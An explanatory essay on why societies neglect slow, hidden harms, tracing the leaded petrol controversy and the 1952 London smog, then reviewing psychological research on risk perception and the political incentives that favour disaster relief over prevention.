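Kehoe was a young doctor at the University of Cincinnati when General Motors hired him in 1924. The lead industry built him a laboratory and paid all of his salary except for one dollar a year, which the university paid. He defended leaded petrol for more than forty years with a four-part argument.

Kehoe began by claiming that lead in the body is natural. At the Dayton plant he had found lead even in workers who never handled the additive. When critics replied that the factory had contaminated them too, he travelled to rural Mexico and found lead in villagers who lived far from any industry. But the villagers cooked in lead-glazed pottery. In a 1965 letter, now in the online archive ToxicDocs (1965), Kehoe answered that years of use had sealed the glaze, and that he had also found lead in food that had never touched the pots. But Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson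 and Robert Kehoe*, points out that lead in the chemicals, instruments and air of Kehoe's laboratory had raised all his readings.

Kehoe argued that the body could cope with this lead. In his experiments, healthy men excreted about as much lead as they took in. The geochemist Clair Patterson objected in *Lead Pollution* that Kehoe had not measured the lead his subjects breathed in. Patterson added that excreting a poison does not show that it had no effect on the body.

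The third claim was that lead is harmless below a threshold. Kehoe wrote that he had never seen a case of lead poisoning in which the patient had less than 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood when the illness began. But he counted only illness that a doctor could diagnose. A child who had become slightly slower at learning would not have counted as a case, so the threshold would have stayed the same however many such children there were.

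Finally, he put the burden of proof on the critics. He promised the 1925 conference that the company would stop selling leaded petrol "from that moment" if anyone showed an actual hazard, but said it would not give up such a useful product because of opinions. Nriagu, drawing on the historian Alan Loeb, explains that the company could hardly lose. It would keep its market if lead was harmless, and even if lead was harmful, it could go on selling for the decades it would take to prove this, while the public bore the damage. The drug law of 1938 would instead put the burden of proof on manufacturers.

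One of the industry's defenders was still arguing in 1975, fairly, that nobody can prove a substance is absolutely safe. But absolute proof of harm is just as hard to produce, and the critics had almost no money to look for it. Industry paid for nearly all research on lead for decades, and Kehoe boasted that his laboratory was the only source of new information on safe levels. The parts of his argument also made one another harder to disprove. If lead was natural, finding it in people proved nothing, and if only diagnosable illness counted, there was no reason to test healthy-looking children. Makers of asbestos and other products used similar demands for proof. By the early 1970s, American petrol contained more than 270,000 tons of lead a year, up from about 100,000 in the early 1950s.

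### Patterson's natural level

Patterson, who worked at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), came across the problem while using traces of lead to study the age of the Earth. Stray lead kept contaminating his samples, so he built a laboratory with filtered air and purified chemicals, where the staff wore gowns and masks. Keeping the contamination out also allowed him to measure how much of it there was.

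In September 1965 he published a paper arguing that Kehoe and others had confused typical levels of lead with natural ones. Part of his evidence came from isotopes, forms of lead whose proportions differ between ore deposits. Caltech's *Lead*, an October summary, reports that the isotope mixture was identical in Los Angeles air, San Diego petrol and snow on a remote Californian mountain. Lead deposited on the nearby ocean floor in prehistoric times had a different mixture.

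Patterson had no uncontaminated people to measure, so he had to infer how much lead a human body would naturally contain. Soil contains about 2,000 times as much calcium as lead. Plants take up calcium more readily than heavy metals, and the animals that eat them filter out more of the heavy metals. He estimated from how barium, another heavy metal, becomes scarcer along the food chain that an uncontaminated mammal would contain about 500,000 times as much calcium as lead. An adult has roughly a kilogram of calcium, which implies about 2 milligrams of lead, but the average American had about 200 milligrams.

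This was a long chain of inference, and Kehoe attacked it. Measurements of Greenland snow soon gave more direct evidence, at least about lead in the air. Each year's snowfall forms a layer, so Patterson and his colleagues could date the lead in it. The lead concentration was already 25 times the natural level at the start of the Industrial Revolution. It had reached 150 times the natural level by about 1940, and then tripled over the next two decades.

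Kehoe reviewed the 1965 paper for the journal. He called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of biology but recommended publication, partly so that readers could see the faults. His letter also rightly pointed out that the medical question was whether the lead did any harm, not whether there was more of it than before. Patterson had shown that exposure was far above natural levels, but he went beyond his evidence when he wrote that the average American was suffering "severe chronic lead insult", a phrase that Caltech's *Getting Lead Out* quotes. Still, he had reason to doubt that the margin of safety was wide. Average blood lead was about a third of the level at which Kehoe recognised poisoning, and few poisons have no effect just below the dose that makes people visibly ill.

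At Senate hearings in 1966, Kehoe conceded that few people would be as certain as he was that lower levels of lead were harmless, and added that he had more experience in the field than anyone alive. Patterson testified a week later that the body's response to a poison changes gradually with exposure. By his own account, he had lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the oil industry, and some Caltech trustees had tried to get him fired.

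### Acting before the harm was clear

The United States began to remove lead from petrol before anyone had convincingly measured its effect on apparently healthy children. Congress passed a new Clean Air Act in 1970, and the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave the problem to two employees in their first jobs there. The two employees, Bridbord and Hanson, describe what happened in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009).

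One reason to remove lead from petrol was that it disables catalytic converters, which car makers planned to use to meet limits on other pollutants. New cars therefore needed lead-free petrol regardless of its effects on health. The EPA also wanted to cut lead in the petrol that older cars used, which required a health argument. It cited evidence that dust near busy roads contained a lot of lead and that children were swallowing the dust. It left out Patterson's work because his results were hard to translate into a limit on lead in petrol and the industry had spent years attacking them.

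The federal health department opposed the EPA's lead rule, and its secretary wrote that there was "no firm evidence" of harm to the general public. Many experts worried that the campaign would draw money away from removing lead paint, the main known cause of severe poisoning in children. The EPA issued the rule in December 1973, aiming to cut lead emissions by 60 to 65% by 1980. Ethyl sued, and the rule took effect only after the EPA won on appeal in 1976. The industry had warned that up to 50 refineries might close, but Bridbord and Hanson knew of only one that did, a small old plant.

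### Needleman's teeth

Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician and psychiatrist, supplied much of the missing evidence. A blood test mainly shows recent exposure, but teeth store lead for years, and children shed them. The Pump Handle describes how he and his colleagues recruited pupils in the first two years of school in Chelsea and Somerville, Massachusetts. More than 2,100 children gave a tooth, and teachers checked that each child had a new gap. The researchers then gave psychological tests to 58 children with high lead levels and 100 with low ones, none of whom had symptoms of lead poisoning.

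*Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children with elevated dentine lead levels* (Needleman, Gunnoe, Leviton and colleagues, 1979) reported that children with high lead levels in their dentine scored lower on IQ, language and attention. None of 39 other factors examined explained the gap. Across all the children, teachers reported more problem behaviour in those with higher lead levels. The IQ gap averaged four points, according to the Environmental Defense Fund.

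No parent or teacher could notice a loss of four IQ points, because children's scores differ by far more than that for other reasons. But the loss matters across a population. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so if every child lost four points, the share scoring below 70 would rise from about 2.3% to about 4.2%.

The study compared children with the highest and lowest lead levels but had not assigned them to those levels, so some unmeasured difference between their families could have explained part of the gap. The psychologist Claire Ernhart raised this kind of objection in 1981. By 1986, after reanalyses of the data, the EPA had confirmed the main findings. In 1990, Ernhart and another psychologist, Sandra Scarr, examined Needleman's printouts as witnesses for companies in a lead pollution case. They accused him of scientific misconduct, saying he had chosen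 his cases in a biased way, accounted poorly for other influences on IQ, and run so many tests that some would show an effect by chance. *On Being a Whistleblower* (Ernhart, Scarr and Geneson, 1993) argues that scientists have a duty to report such suspicions.

*Salem Comes to the National Institutes of Health* (1992) is Needleman's own partisan account, but it gives a strong answer to the charge about case selection. The computer code that excluded children used fixed criteria, such as head injury, and appeared 24 times in the printouts his accusers had read. At a public hearing, Scarr agreed that she had grounds for suspicion but no specific charge of misconduct. A University of Pittsburgh panel cleared him in May 1992.

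Federal investigators also found no misconduct, though Education Week's *Health Column* (1994) reports that they found errors and misrepresentations in his published accounts. They asked him to send corrections to the journals, according to LEAD Action News' *Lead Industry Accusations Don't Hold Water* (1994). According to his obituary in Valley News, they did not find that the mistakes had changed his conclusions. More than a dozen later studies also found harm at low levels of lead, so the case against lead no longer depended on his work.

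### The fall in blood lead

Blood lead fell along with the use of lead in petrol. The share of American children aged 1 to 5 with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood dropped by 98% between the late 1970s and 1999–2002. Less lead in food and paint also helped. The table treats 100 grams of blood as a decilitre, which is close enough for comparison.

| | Micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood | Source |
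| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural level, as Patterson estimated it | Under 1 | Patterson |
| Average American, 1960s | 25 | Patterson |
| Kehoe's threshold for poisoning, 1965 | 80 | ToxicDocs |
| Level of concern for children, early 1970s | 40 | Bridbord and Hanson |
| Average American child, 1978 | 15 | Needleman |
| Average American child, 1998 | 3.6 | Needleman |
| Level of concern for children, 2009 | 10 | Bridbord and Hanson |

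The official level of concern fell partly because the phase-out made better research possible. In the 1970s nearly every American child had more than 10 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood, so researchers had no children with low exposure for comparison. Kehoe's comparison groups had also been exposed to lead, but he took the lead in their bodies as proof that it was natural.

The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Many poorer countries kept selling it, and the United Nations Environment Programme began a campaign against it in 2002. Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in July 2021. Small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

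### How much damage lead did

*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimated that lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points. The average loss was 2.6 points per person, and 5.9 for people born between 1966 and 1970. The researchers combined national blood surveys with an estimate of how IQ falls as blood lead rises. The surveys began only in 1976, so the researchers estimated children's blood lead in earlier years from the amount of leaded petrol in use. Blood tests also cannot show whether lead came from petrol, paint or pipes.

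The total also depends heavily on what lead does at low doses. *Low-level environmental lead exposure and children's intellectual function* (Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues, 2005) pooled data on 1,333 children. IQ fell by 3.9 points as blood lead rose from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre, but by only 1.1 points between 20 and 30. If poverty or poor schooling explains some of the steep drop at low doses, the national total is too high. Ordinary test results cannot show whether it is, because average performance was rising for other reasons and test publishers periodically reset the average to 100.

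The estimate for mental illness is less certain. In *Contribution of childhood lead exposure to psychopathology in the US population over the past 75 years*, McFarland, Reuben and Hauer (2024) attributed 151 million extra cases of mental disorder to lead. They applied a link found in one group of New Zealanders to the whole American population. New Zealand was a good place to study the link because children from rich and poor families there had similar lead levels. But the link was modest, and a small error in its estimated size would change the total by tens of millions of cases.

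Heart disease may account for most deaths from lead. Researchers agree that lead kills many people this way, but their estimates of how many differ several-fold. *Low-level lead exposure and mortality in US adults* (Lanphear, Rauch and colleagues, 2018) followed 14,289 adults whose blood had been tested between 1988 and 1994. It attributed 256,000 American deaths a year from cardiovascular disease to lead, although it had only one blood test per person and could not fully rule out the effects of differences in smoking and income. *Global health burden and cost of lead exposure in children and adults* (Larsen and Sánchez-Triana, 2023) estimated that lead from all sources caused 5.5 million cardiovascular deaths worldwide in 2019. That is six times the estimate of the Global Burden of Disease project, which counted only deaths that lead causes by raising blood pressure.

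### A smog that could be counted

From 5 to 9 December 1952, cold, still air trapped coal smoke over London. Greater London registered 2,062 deaths in the week ending 6 December and 4,703 the next week, according to *Mortality in the London fog incident, 1952* (Logan, 1953). Most of the dead had heart or lung disease, and the deaths caused by the smog could be detected in the totals but not identified individually. Chance alone would seldom move a weekly count of about 2,000 by more than 90, so the smog was the only plausible explanation for most of the rise.

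The government first estimated that the 1952 London fog had killed about 4,000 people. Mortality stayed high for weeks after the smoke cleared, and officials blamed influenza for the later deaths. In *Reassessment of the lethal London fog of 1952*, Bell and Davis (2001) counted about 12,000 extra deaths up to the end of February 1953. In a subsequent study with Tony Fletcher, they calculated that only an extremely severe influenza epidemic could have caused most of the later deaths. The higher figure is plausible but less certain than the first, because winter deaths vary a great deal and later deaths are harder to link to a particular week of smoke.

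Parliament passed a Clean Air Act in 1956, less than four years after the smog. If the same 12,000 deaths had occurred evenly over ten years, they would have added about 23 a week, well within normal variation. Londoners had been breathing coal smoke every winter for generations. Any deaths it caused in an ordinary week were already included in the background rate that officials used to estimate the smog's death toll.

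## What psychologists have found since the 1970s

Psychologists began measuring public attitudes to risk in the 1970s and found that people strongly fear some hidden dangers but are almost indifferent to others. Nuclear power is one of the technologies people fear most, although radiation is invisible and the cancers it causes take years to appear. Invisibility alone therefore does not explain why people neglect some risks. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and some have held up much better than others in later tests.

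### Dread and unknown risk

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues published a survey of 76 people in Oregon, members of the League of Women Voters and their husbands. Some participants judged the risk of dying from each of 30 activities and technologies, such as skiing, smoking and nuclear power, and others judged the benefits of each. All then rated nine features of each risk, including how soon it kills, whether people take it on voluntarily and how well scientists understand it.

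The researchers looked for features whose ratings rose and fell together, and found two main groups, which they called dread risk and unknown risk. Hazards high in dread risk cause gut-level fear and can kill many people at once. Hazards high in unknown risk are new and slow to do harm, and neither scientists nor the people exposed understand them well. In later surveys, the second group of features also included having effects that nobody can observe. Slovic eventually mapped 81 hazards on these two dimensions, and Weber reproduces the map in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006). On the map, reactor accidents are high in dread risk and radiation is high in unknown risk.

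Slovic found that the more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. In *Perception of risk* (1987), he argued that well-meant safety policies may fail if policymakers do not understand how the public thinks about danger.

In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the 1978 survey with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. The ranking of the 30 items by perceived risk had changed little (a rank correlation of 0.83). Participants who judged risk gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others relative to it. The table shows average ratings for some of the items.

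| | Perceived risk | Delay (1 = immediate, 7 = delayed) | Dread (1 = low, 7 = high) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handguns | 77 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| Nuclear power | 64 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| Smoking | 56 | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| Motor vehicles | 50 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Vaccinations | 20 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| X-rays | 20 | 5.7 | 2.5 |
| Food colouring | 17 | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Participants judged nuclear power riskier than smoking or cars, both of which kill far more Americans, so people can worry too much about an invisible harm. But participants put X-rays, which also expose people to radiation, near the bottom of the list, and gave vaccines the same low score. Some parents fear vaccines more than the evidence warrants, but they are too few to noticeably change an average like this one.

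In the published averages for all 30 items, perceived risk had a correlation of about 0.7 with dread and about −0.5 with delay. People therefore tended to see slow hazards as less dangerous, unless something else about them was frightening. Some of these judgements were accurate, since food colouring is safer than a handgun. People rated smoking as high-risk despite its long delay and low dread, but by 2013 Americans had heard decades of warnings about it.

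The surveys are less informative about what people want done. In 1978, participants wanted larger reductions in the risks they judged higher, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups. In 2013, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. Participants gave handguns the highest risk score, yet on average they considered the current level of risk about acceptable. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that the link may have disappeared partly because participants now believed scientists understood the risks of all 30 items well.

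The two dimensions also describe averages better than they describe individuals. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, surveyed 382 people about an updated list that included global warming and fake news. They found the same two dimensions in the average answers, but only modest support for them when they analysed each person's answers separately.

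A more basic limit is that researchers can ask only about hazards already identified. Slovic's "unknown risks" are those that people have heard of but know they do not understand. A pregnant woman who took DES in 1955 had never heard that it might give her daughter cancer, so she had nothing to dread. The surveys help explain how people react after a warning, but not why the warning took so long.

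### Learning from experience

If a danger does harm 1% of the time, about 82% of people who encounter it 20 times will never see any harm (0.99²⁰). The other 18% will see harm at least once, so to them the rate will seem to be 5% or higher, and neither group will observe the true rate. A person would need about 300 encounters to have a 95% chance of seeing harm even once, by the rule of three.

Weber, Shafir and Blais tested how people choose when they learn in this way. One deck held 50 cards worth $9 each. The other held 45 cards worth $10 and five worth nothing, so both decks paid $9 on average. Participants sampled cards from both decks for as long as they liked, putting each one back, and then chose one deck to draw from for real money. 24% chose the sure $9. In a second experiment, participants saw pie charts with the exact odds instead, and 72% chose the sure $9.

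The people who sampled the cards behaved as if the rare zero hardly mattered. Weber's explanation is that people give the latest card more weight than earlier ones when they update their impressions. A rare card has usually not come up recently, so people neglect it. When it has just come up, they give it too much weight. If people do the same outside the laboratory, we can expect them to ignore a rare danger most of the time and overreact just after it strikes.

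Another result from the same experiments does not fit this explanation. When participants chose between a sure $1 and an even chance of $2 or nothing, 58% took the sure dollar after sampling and 24% after seeing the odds. Neither outcome of that gamble is rare, so something other than the neglect of rare events must have contributed to the difference.

Later research has found a smaller gap than the 48 points in the $9 experiment. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, combined more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The choices of people who sampled outcomes and people who read the odds differed by 9.7 percentage points on average. The gap was about 20 points when one option was safe and the other risky, and almost nothing when both were risky.

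The largest cause of the description-experience gap was that people stopped sampling too soon. The median participant drew 20 times from the two options combined, and in 36% of trials the participant missed at least one possible outcome. Researchers disagree about what remains after accounting for this. Wulff and colleagues still found a gap after almost eliminating the sampling error, but Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues found that the usual pattern reversed, in *The reversed description-experience gap*. Either way, small samples are a problem, because even a perfectly rational person cannot learn about a danger from a sample that does not include it.

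The difference between reading about risks and learning about them from experience may explain some disputes about vaccines. Weber describes parents who read that a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough causes high fever in up to 1 child in 1,000 and seizures in about 1 in 14,000. Some decide against it, while their doctor, who remembers thousands of vaccinations without a seizure, recommends it. The doctor is right, but memory is not a good reason, because a doctor who had vaccinated 3,000 children would have about an 81% chance of never having seen a side effect that affects 1 in 14,000, however serious. The better reason is that researchers have studied very large numbers of children and compared the vaccine's risks with those of the diseases.

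Latency makes experience even less useful than in the card game, where participants saw a card's value as soon as they turned it over. A doctor who prescribed DES in 1950 would have had to wait about 19 years for a typical resulting cancer to appear in a patient's daughter. Prescribing it to more women in the meantime would have taught the doctor nothing about that risk. Emery Hayhurst overlooked this kind of delay in 1925 when he took 27 months of sales without recognised poisonings as evidence that leaded petrol was safe.

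### Harm now and harm later

Another explanation is hyperbolic discounting, in which people know about a future harm but keep putting off action to prevent it. Psychologists often describe it with the formula *H*/(1 + *kt*), where *H* is the size of a harm, *t* is the delay in years and *k* measures impatience. People who discount this way care much more about whether something happens today or in a year than whether it happens in five years or six.

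Suppose a precaution costs 60 and prevents a harm of 100 five years later, and that *k* is 0.2. If the person has to pay today, the harm counts as 100/(1 + 0.2 × 5) = 50, so the precaution does not seem worthwhile. If the payment is ten years away and the harm fifteen, the cost counts as 20 and the harm as 25, so the person plans to pay. Ten years later, the cost is immediate and counts as 60, the harm counts as 50, and the person puts off the precaution. Someone who discounted at a constant yearly rate would make the same choice both times.

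Procrastination of this kind may help explain why smokers keep planning to stop next year. It explains less about DES, since the doctors who prescribed it were not putting off a sacrifice they knew they should make. Hyperbolic discounting also doesn't make people especially indifferent to the distant future. With *k* at 0.2, a harm 50 years away gets about 9% of the weight it would have if it happened now. A constant rate of 20%, which gives the same result after one year, would leave it with about 0.01%.

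Weber says hyperbolic discounting mostly describes people's behaviour rather than explaining it. One proposed explanation is that people think about distant events in abstract terms, which arouse less emotion. Another is that people tend to think first of reasons for having something now, which makes it harder to think of reasons to wait. Weber and her colleagues greatly reduced people's discounting by asking them to list the reasons for waiting first. Impatience is probably not a fixed preference if the order of two questions can change it so much.

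Discounting one's own pleasures is also different from discounting other people's lives. *Discounting Human Lives* describes a survey by the American research institute Resources for the Future, which asked 2,600 people to choose between two imaginary programmes. One would save lives immediately, and the other in 5 to 100 years. The researchers used the answers to work out how many future lives people valued as much as one life today.

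Cropper, Aydede and Portney surveyed 3,000 households for *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994). For the median respondent, saving one life today was worth as much as saving 6 lives in 25 years or 45 lives in 100 years. The first comparison implies a discount rate of about 7.4% a year and the second about 3.9%. At a constant 7.4%, one life today would equal about 1,300 lives in 100 years. The rate therefore fell as the delay grew, as in hyperbolic discounting, but most people still gave future lives much less weight than present ones.

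The psychologist Shane Frederick replied in 2003 that the answer depends on how researchers ask. He worded the question several ways and got very different discount rates. With some wordings, most people valued present and future lives equally. His objection is convincing, because a choice between two programmes can reflect more than the value of a life. Someone may prefer to save people today because a programme could fail over a century, or because future doctors might save the later victims anyway. Neither reason implies that a death in 100 years matters less, so nobody should use the figure of 45 lives to justify an official discount rate.

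### Identified victims

People may also care less about statistical victims because they cannot picture anyone in particular. Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect. It is hard to test because a description of a victim usually gives other reasons to help, such as age or poverty. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, tried to isolate the effect by leaving out all personal details. They reported that people gave more when the researchers had already determined who the victim was, even though the givers learned nothing else about that person.

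The best-known experiment is in *Sympathy and callousness* (2007), by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic. Participants could donate part of their payment to a charity that fights hunger in Africa. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, while others read statistics about millions of hungry people. Those who read about Rokia gave roughly twice as much. The researchers argued that people give according to their immediate feelings and therefore give too large a share of help to identified victims.

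The result has not held up. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, the experiment's entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat it, which Maier and colleagues made in 2024 and which failed. They estimated the effect at zero, with a plausible upper limit of 0.3% of the variation in people's responses. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated a related experiment from 2005 with 2,003 Americans and also found no sign that people give more to a single identified victim.

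These experiments tested small online donations, so they do not rule out that a named victim can move a parliament or a jury. But they undermine the claim that societies neglect statistical victims because people generally lack sympathy for statistics. Statistical victims are still at a disadvantage, since people who do not know what harmed them cannot ask for sympathy.

### Slow change

When a harm builds up gradually, people have no particular moment at which to react. Climate change is the usual example. Weber pointed out in 2006 that in many parts of the world, few people had personally noticed serious effects of warming, so anyone who judged the danger by experience would not be alarmed.

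In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), Liu, Snell and colleagues tested whether presenting the same trend differently makes it seem more serious. They told 799 people about an invented town with cold winters and a lake for skating. Half saw a graph of average winter temperatures from 1939 to 2019. The others saw a record of whether the lake had frozen in each of those years. The researchers generated the graphs in pairs so that the trend was equally strong in both.

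People who saw the lake record rated the town as more affected by climate change than people who saw the temperature graph did (7.5 out of 10 compared with 6.6). The standardised difference was 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person in the lake group gave a higher rating than about two thirds of the temperature group. The team found a similar difference with records from five real lakes, and the effect remained when they added a trend line to the temperature graph.

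People apparently found the lake records more serious partly because they saw a sudden change in them. In a further experiment with 398 people, 73% of those who saw a lake record thought it contained a sudden shift, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures, although the researchers had made both change at a steady rate. Emotion may also contribute, since a lake that no longer freezes means no skating. Replacing "froze" with a neutral label about temperature made some difference where the trend was unclear, but little where it was obvious.

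The experiment had no correct answer, so 6.6 may have been too low, or 7.5 too high. The lake record also made people more concerned by giving some of them a false impression, which makes it an awkward way to inform the public. Participants saw 80 years in a single graph, while residents of a real town experience one winter at a time. Liu and colleagues cite a Florida survey in which many people could not detect how temperatures had changed over five years, and their political views affected their sense of risk more than the actual temperatures did.

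Officials count the children whose blood lead exceeds a fixed level. This count is easier to grasp than an average, but it can hide harm to children below that level. Robert Kehoe's threshold for lead poisoning reduced a continuous measure to two categories, poisoned or not, and nearly every child was classed as not poisoned.

Even people who notice a slow danger have other things to worry about. In an experiment that Weber describes, Argentine farmers imagined planning their crops, first without a seasonal forecast and then with one that predicted bad conditions. The forecast made them more worried about the climate but less worried about politics, although the political situation had not changed. Weber thinks people have a "finite pool of worry". She also suggests they tend to take one precaution and then stop, even when several would be better. For example, farmers who could store grain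 were less likely to have signed up for crop insurance. But a farmer with a grain store may need less insurance, so this is weak evidence of a bias.

### Reluctance to warn

Someone who recognises a hidden danger may have reasons to keep quiet. A person who warns of a 5% risk will appear wrong 19 times out of 20, even if the estimate is correct. Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) examined this problem in *Crying wolf*, which reports ten studies with 5,342 participants.

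In the first study, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts who saw a 5% chance of a new virus that would kill millions. They could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine, but the money would be wasted if the virus never appeared. Those who would have to warn under their own name expected more blame than those who could warn anonymously, and were less willing to warn (4.56 compared with 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7).

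In a second experiment, some participants imagined a storm with a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and others imagined one with a 99% chance of killing a million, so the expected number of deaths was almost the same. By default they would warn about the storm under their own name, but they could give up a quarter of a month's income to stay anonymous. Willingness to pay averaged 3.67 for the unlikely storm and 3.24 for the likely one. Elected local officials also had a stronger preference for anonymity when a financial loss was unlikely but large, and AI researchers expected more criticism for warning of unlikely AI disasters than of more likely but smaller harms.

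The fear of blame seems well founded. Caviola and colleagues also found that judges and lawyers considered a warning less justified if the danger did not occur. People were more willing to warn when others had already warned or when there was objective evidence. Warners who had said the danger was unlikely lost less trust when nothing happened.

These differences are modest, and all the warnings were imaginary. Even the people who had to use their own names were slightly more willing than unwilling to warn about the virus. In real life, people sometimes have an incentive to warn, because an alarming prediction can bring attention and money. The experiments also tested sudden disasters, where everyone soon learns whether the warning was right. When a harm takes decades to appear, people who warn about it have to suffer for it long before they can be proved right. By his own account, Clair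 Patterson suffered for his 1965 warning about lead, three decades before the United States banned leaded petrol for cars.

### Which explanations have the best evidence

The evidence is strongest for the problem of small samples. They often miss rare outcomes, whatever people's psychology is like, and data from tens of thousands of choices confirm that people often stop looking before they have seen every outcome. The problem also fits the history of DES, since the doctors who prescribed it had no cancers to observe. The evidence for further biases in how people learn from experience is much less settled.

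Dread and unknown risk rank second as an explanation. Three surveys over more than forty years found these same two dimensions, but the dimensions describe people's fear better than their demands for action, and they explain overreaction at least as well as neglect. Hyperbolic discounting ranks third. Its basic pattern is well established, but it describes how people postpone burdens they know about, so it has limited use in explaining the neglect of harms that nobody has noticed.

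The research on slow change and on reluctance to warn is newer, and each relies mainly on evidence from one team. The evidence on slow change is stronger, because Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment and used real climate records, while the research on warnings relies on imagined situations. Surveys on future lives provide weaker evidence still, because a change of wording can remove the preference they are supposed to measure. The identifiable victim effect offered the most direct psychological explanation for the neglect of statistical victims, but it has the weakest support because the two large replications found no effect.

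## What keeps governments, courts and firms from acting

People can understand a harm and still do little about it, because the institutions they work in reward them for other things or limit what they can do. A politician who prevents a flood may win no votes for it, and a judge cannot compensate a victim who never sues.

### Why a few firms can outweigh millions of people

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a rule would cost each of five firms $20 million a year and prevent $300 million a year in harm to 30 million people. Its benefits would be three times its costs, but each person would gain only $10 a year.

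A firm can profit from spending $1 million on lobbying if this raises the chance of defeating the rule by more than 5 percentage points. A citizen who gives $10 to a campaign for the rule barely affects the outcome, and will get the same protection without giving anything if the campaign succeeds. A dollar from each of the 30 million people would raise $30 million, but each has a reason to leave the giving to others. When the harm is also invisible, they don't know that they have $10 to gain.

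Governments do sometimes pass such rules. The political scientist James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), called this "entrepreneurial politics", because passing them usually takes a skilled campaigner who can use a scandal or crisis to rouse the public. Senator Kefauver, for example, needed the thalidomide scandal to pass the drug law of 1962. Slow harms rarely cause scandals. The deaths of 1924 did cause one over leaded petrol, but they drew attention to the factories rather than the exhaust.

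Wilson also described cases where a rule has organised groups on both sides. Lead in petrol became such a case when American car makers needed lead-free petrol for their catalytic converters. Ethyl still had a lot to lose if the lead was removed, but the car industry now wanted it gone.

### Votes for relief and votes for prevention

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested whether American voters reward presidents for preparing for disasters. It combined results from about 3,100 counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and $195 million a year on preparedness, such as flood control and firefighter training.

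The researchers compared each county's results across elections and adjusted for national swings, so permanent differences between counties could not explain the findings. If relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points there. At the average rate, one extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending produced no detectable gain in votes.

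Preparedness was nevertheless good value. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles reduced damage in the current cycle by an estimated 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the increase saved about $49.4 million and cost $6.7 million, a saving of about $7.37 per dollar spent within one cycle. Because flood walls and similar projects last longer than one cycle, Healy and Malhotra put the total saving at about $15 per dollar spent, allowing for 4% interest and 6% depreciation a year.

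The standard error of the estimate implies a 95% range of about $1.60 to $13 saved per dollar within one cycle. The next dollar would probably save less than the average one, because governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first. But even the bottom of the range exceeds the dollar spent.

Despite the paper's title, its data gave little support to the idea that voters simply favour the most recent events. Relief in the year before an election won about as many votes as relief over three years. Voters also failed to reward preparedness projects that began and ended within a single presidential term, so confusion about which president deserved credit is probably not the main reason preparedness goes unrewarded. The form of the spending mattered more, since direct payments to individuals won votes but collective relief, such as money for clearing debris, did not. Only 0.4% of preparedness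 money went to individuals, so the data can't show whether voters would reward a president who paid to protect their own homes.

Voters can remember help for several years. Bechtel and Hainmueller estimated that the German government's response to the 2002 Elbe floods gained the ruling party 7 percentage points in the affected areas. About a quarter of that gain remained at the 2005 election, and none in 2009.

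Studies in other countries have had mixed results:

- In France, Morvan and Paty (2024), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, studied towns whose mayors sought re-election between 2008 and 2020. Disasters reduced a mayor's chances of winning. Prevention plans limited the damage to the town's budget but won the mayor no votes.
- In Malawi, Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, asked people in a region that floods almost every year to choose between imaginary candidates for parliament. They favoured candidates who had worked on relief over those who had worked on preparedness. When they learned that the preparations had actually reduced the damage, they valued them about as much as effective relief.
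- In Brazil, voters rewarded the president's party for preparedness as well as relief after droughts, according to a study that Hartmann summarises, but the effect of relief was larger and more consistent.
- In Mexico City, Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez (2025), in *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy*, found that a programme to help households cope with water shortages increased support for the party in charge of it.

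*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) is the main challenge to Healy and Malhotra's interpretation. In its 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief, while 20% wanted the reverse. Prevention had majority support even among people who distrusted the government. Ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other measures. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters fail to reward prevention because they seldom hear about it, whereas relief follows an event that is already in the news.

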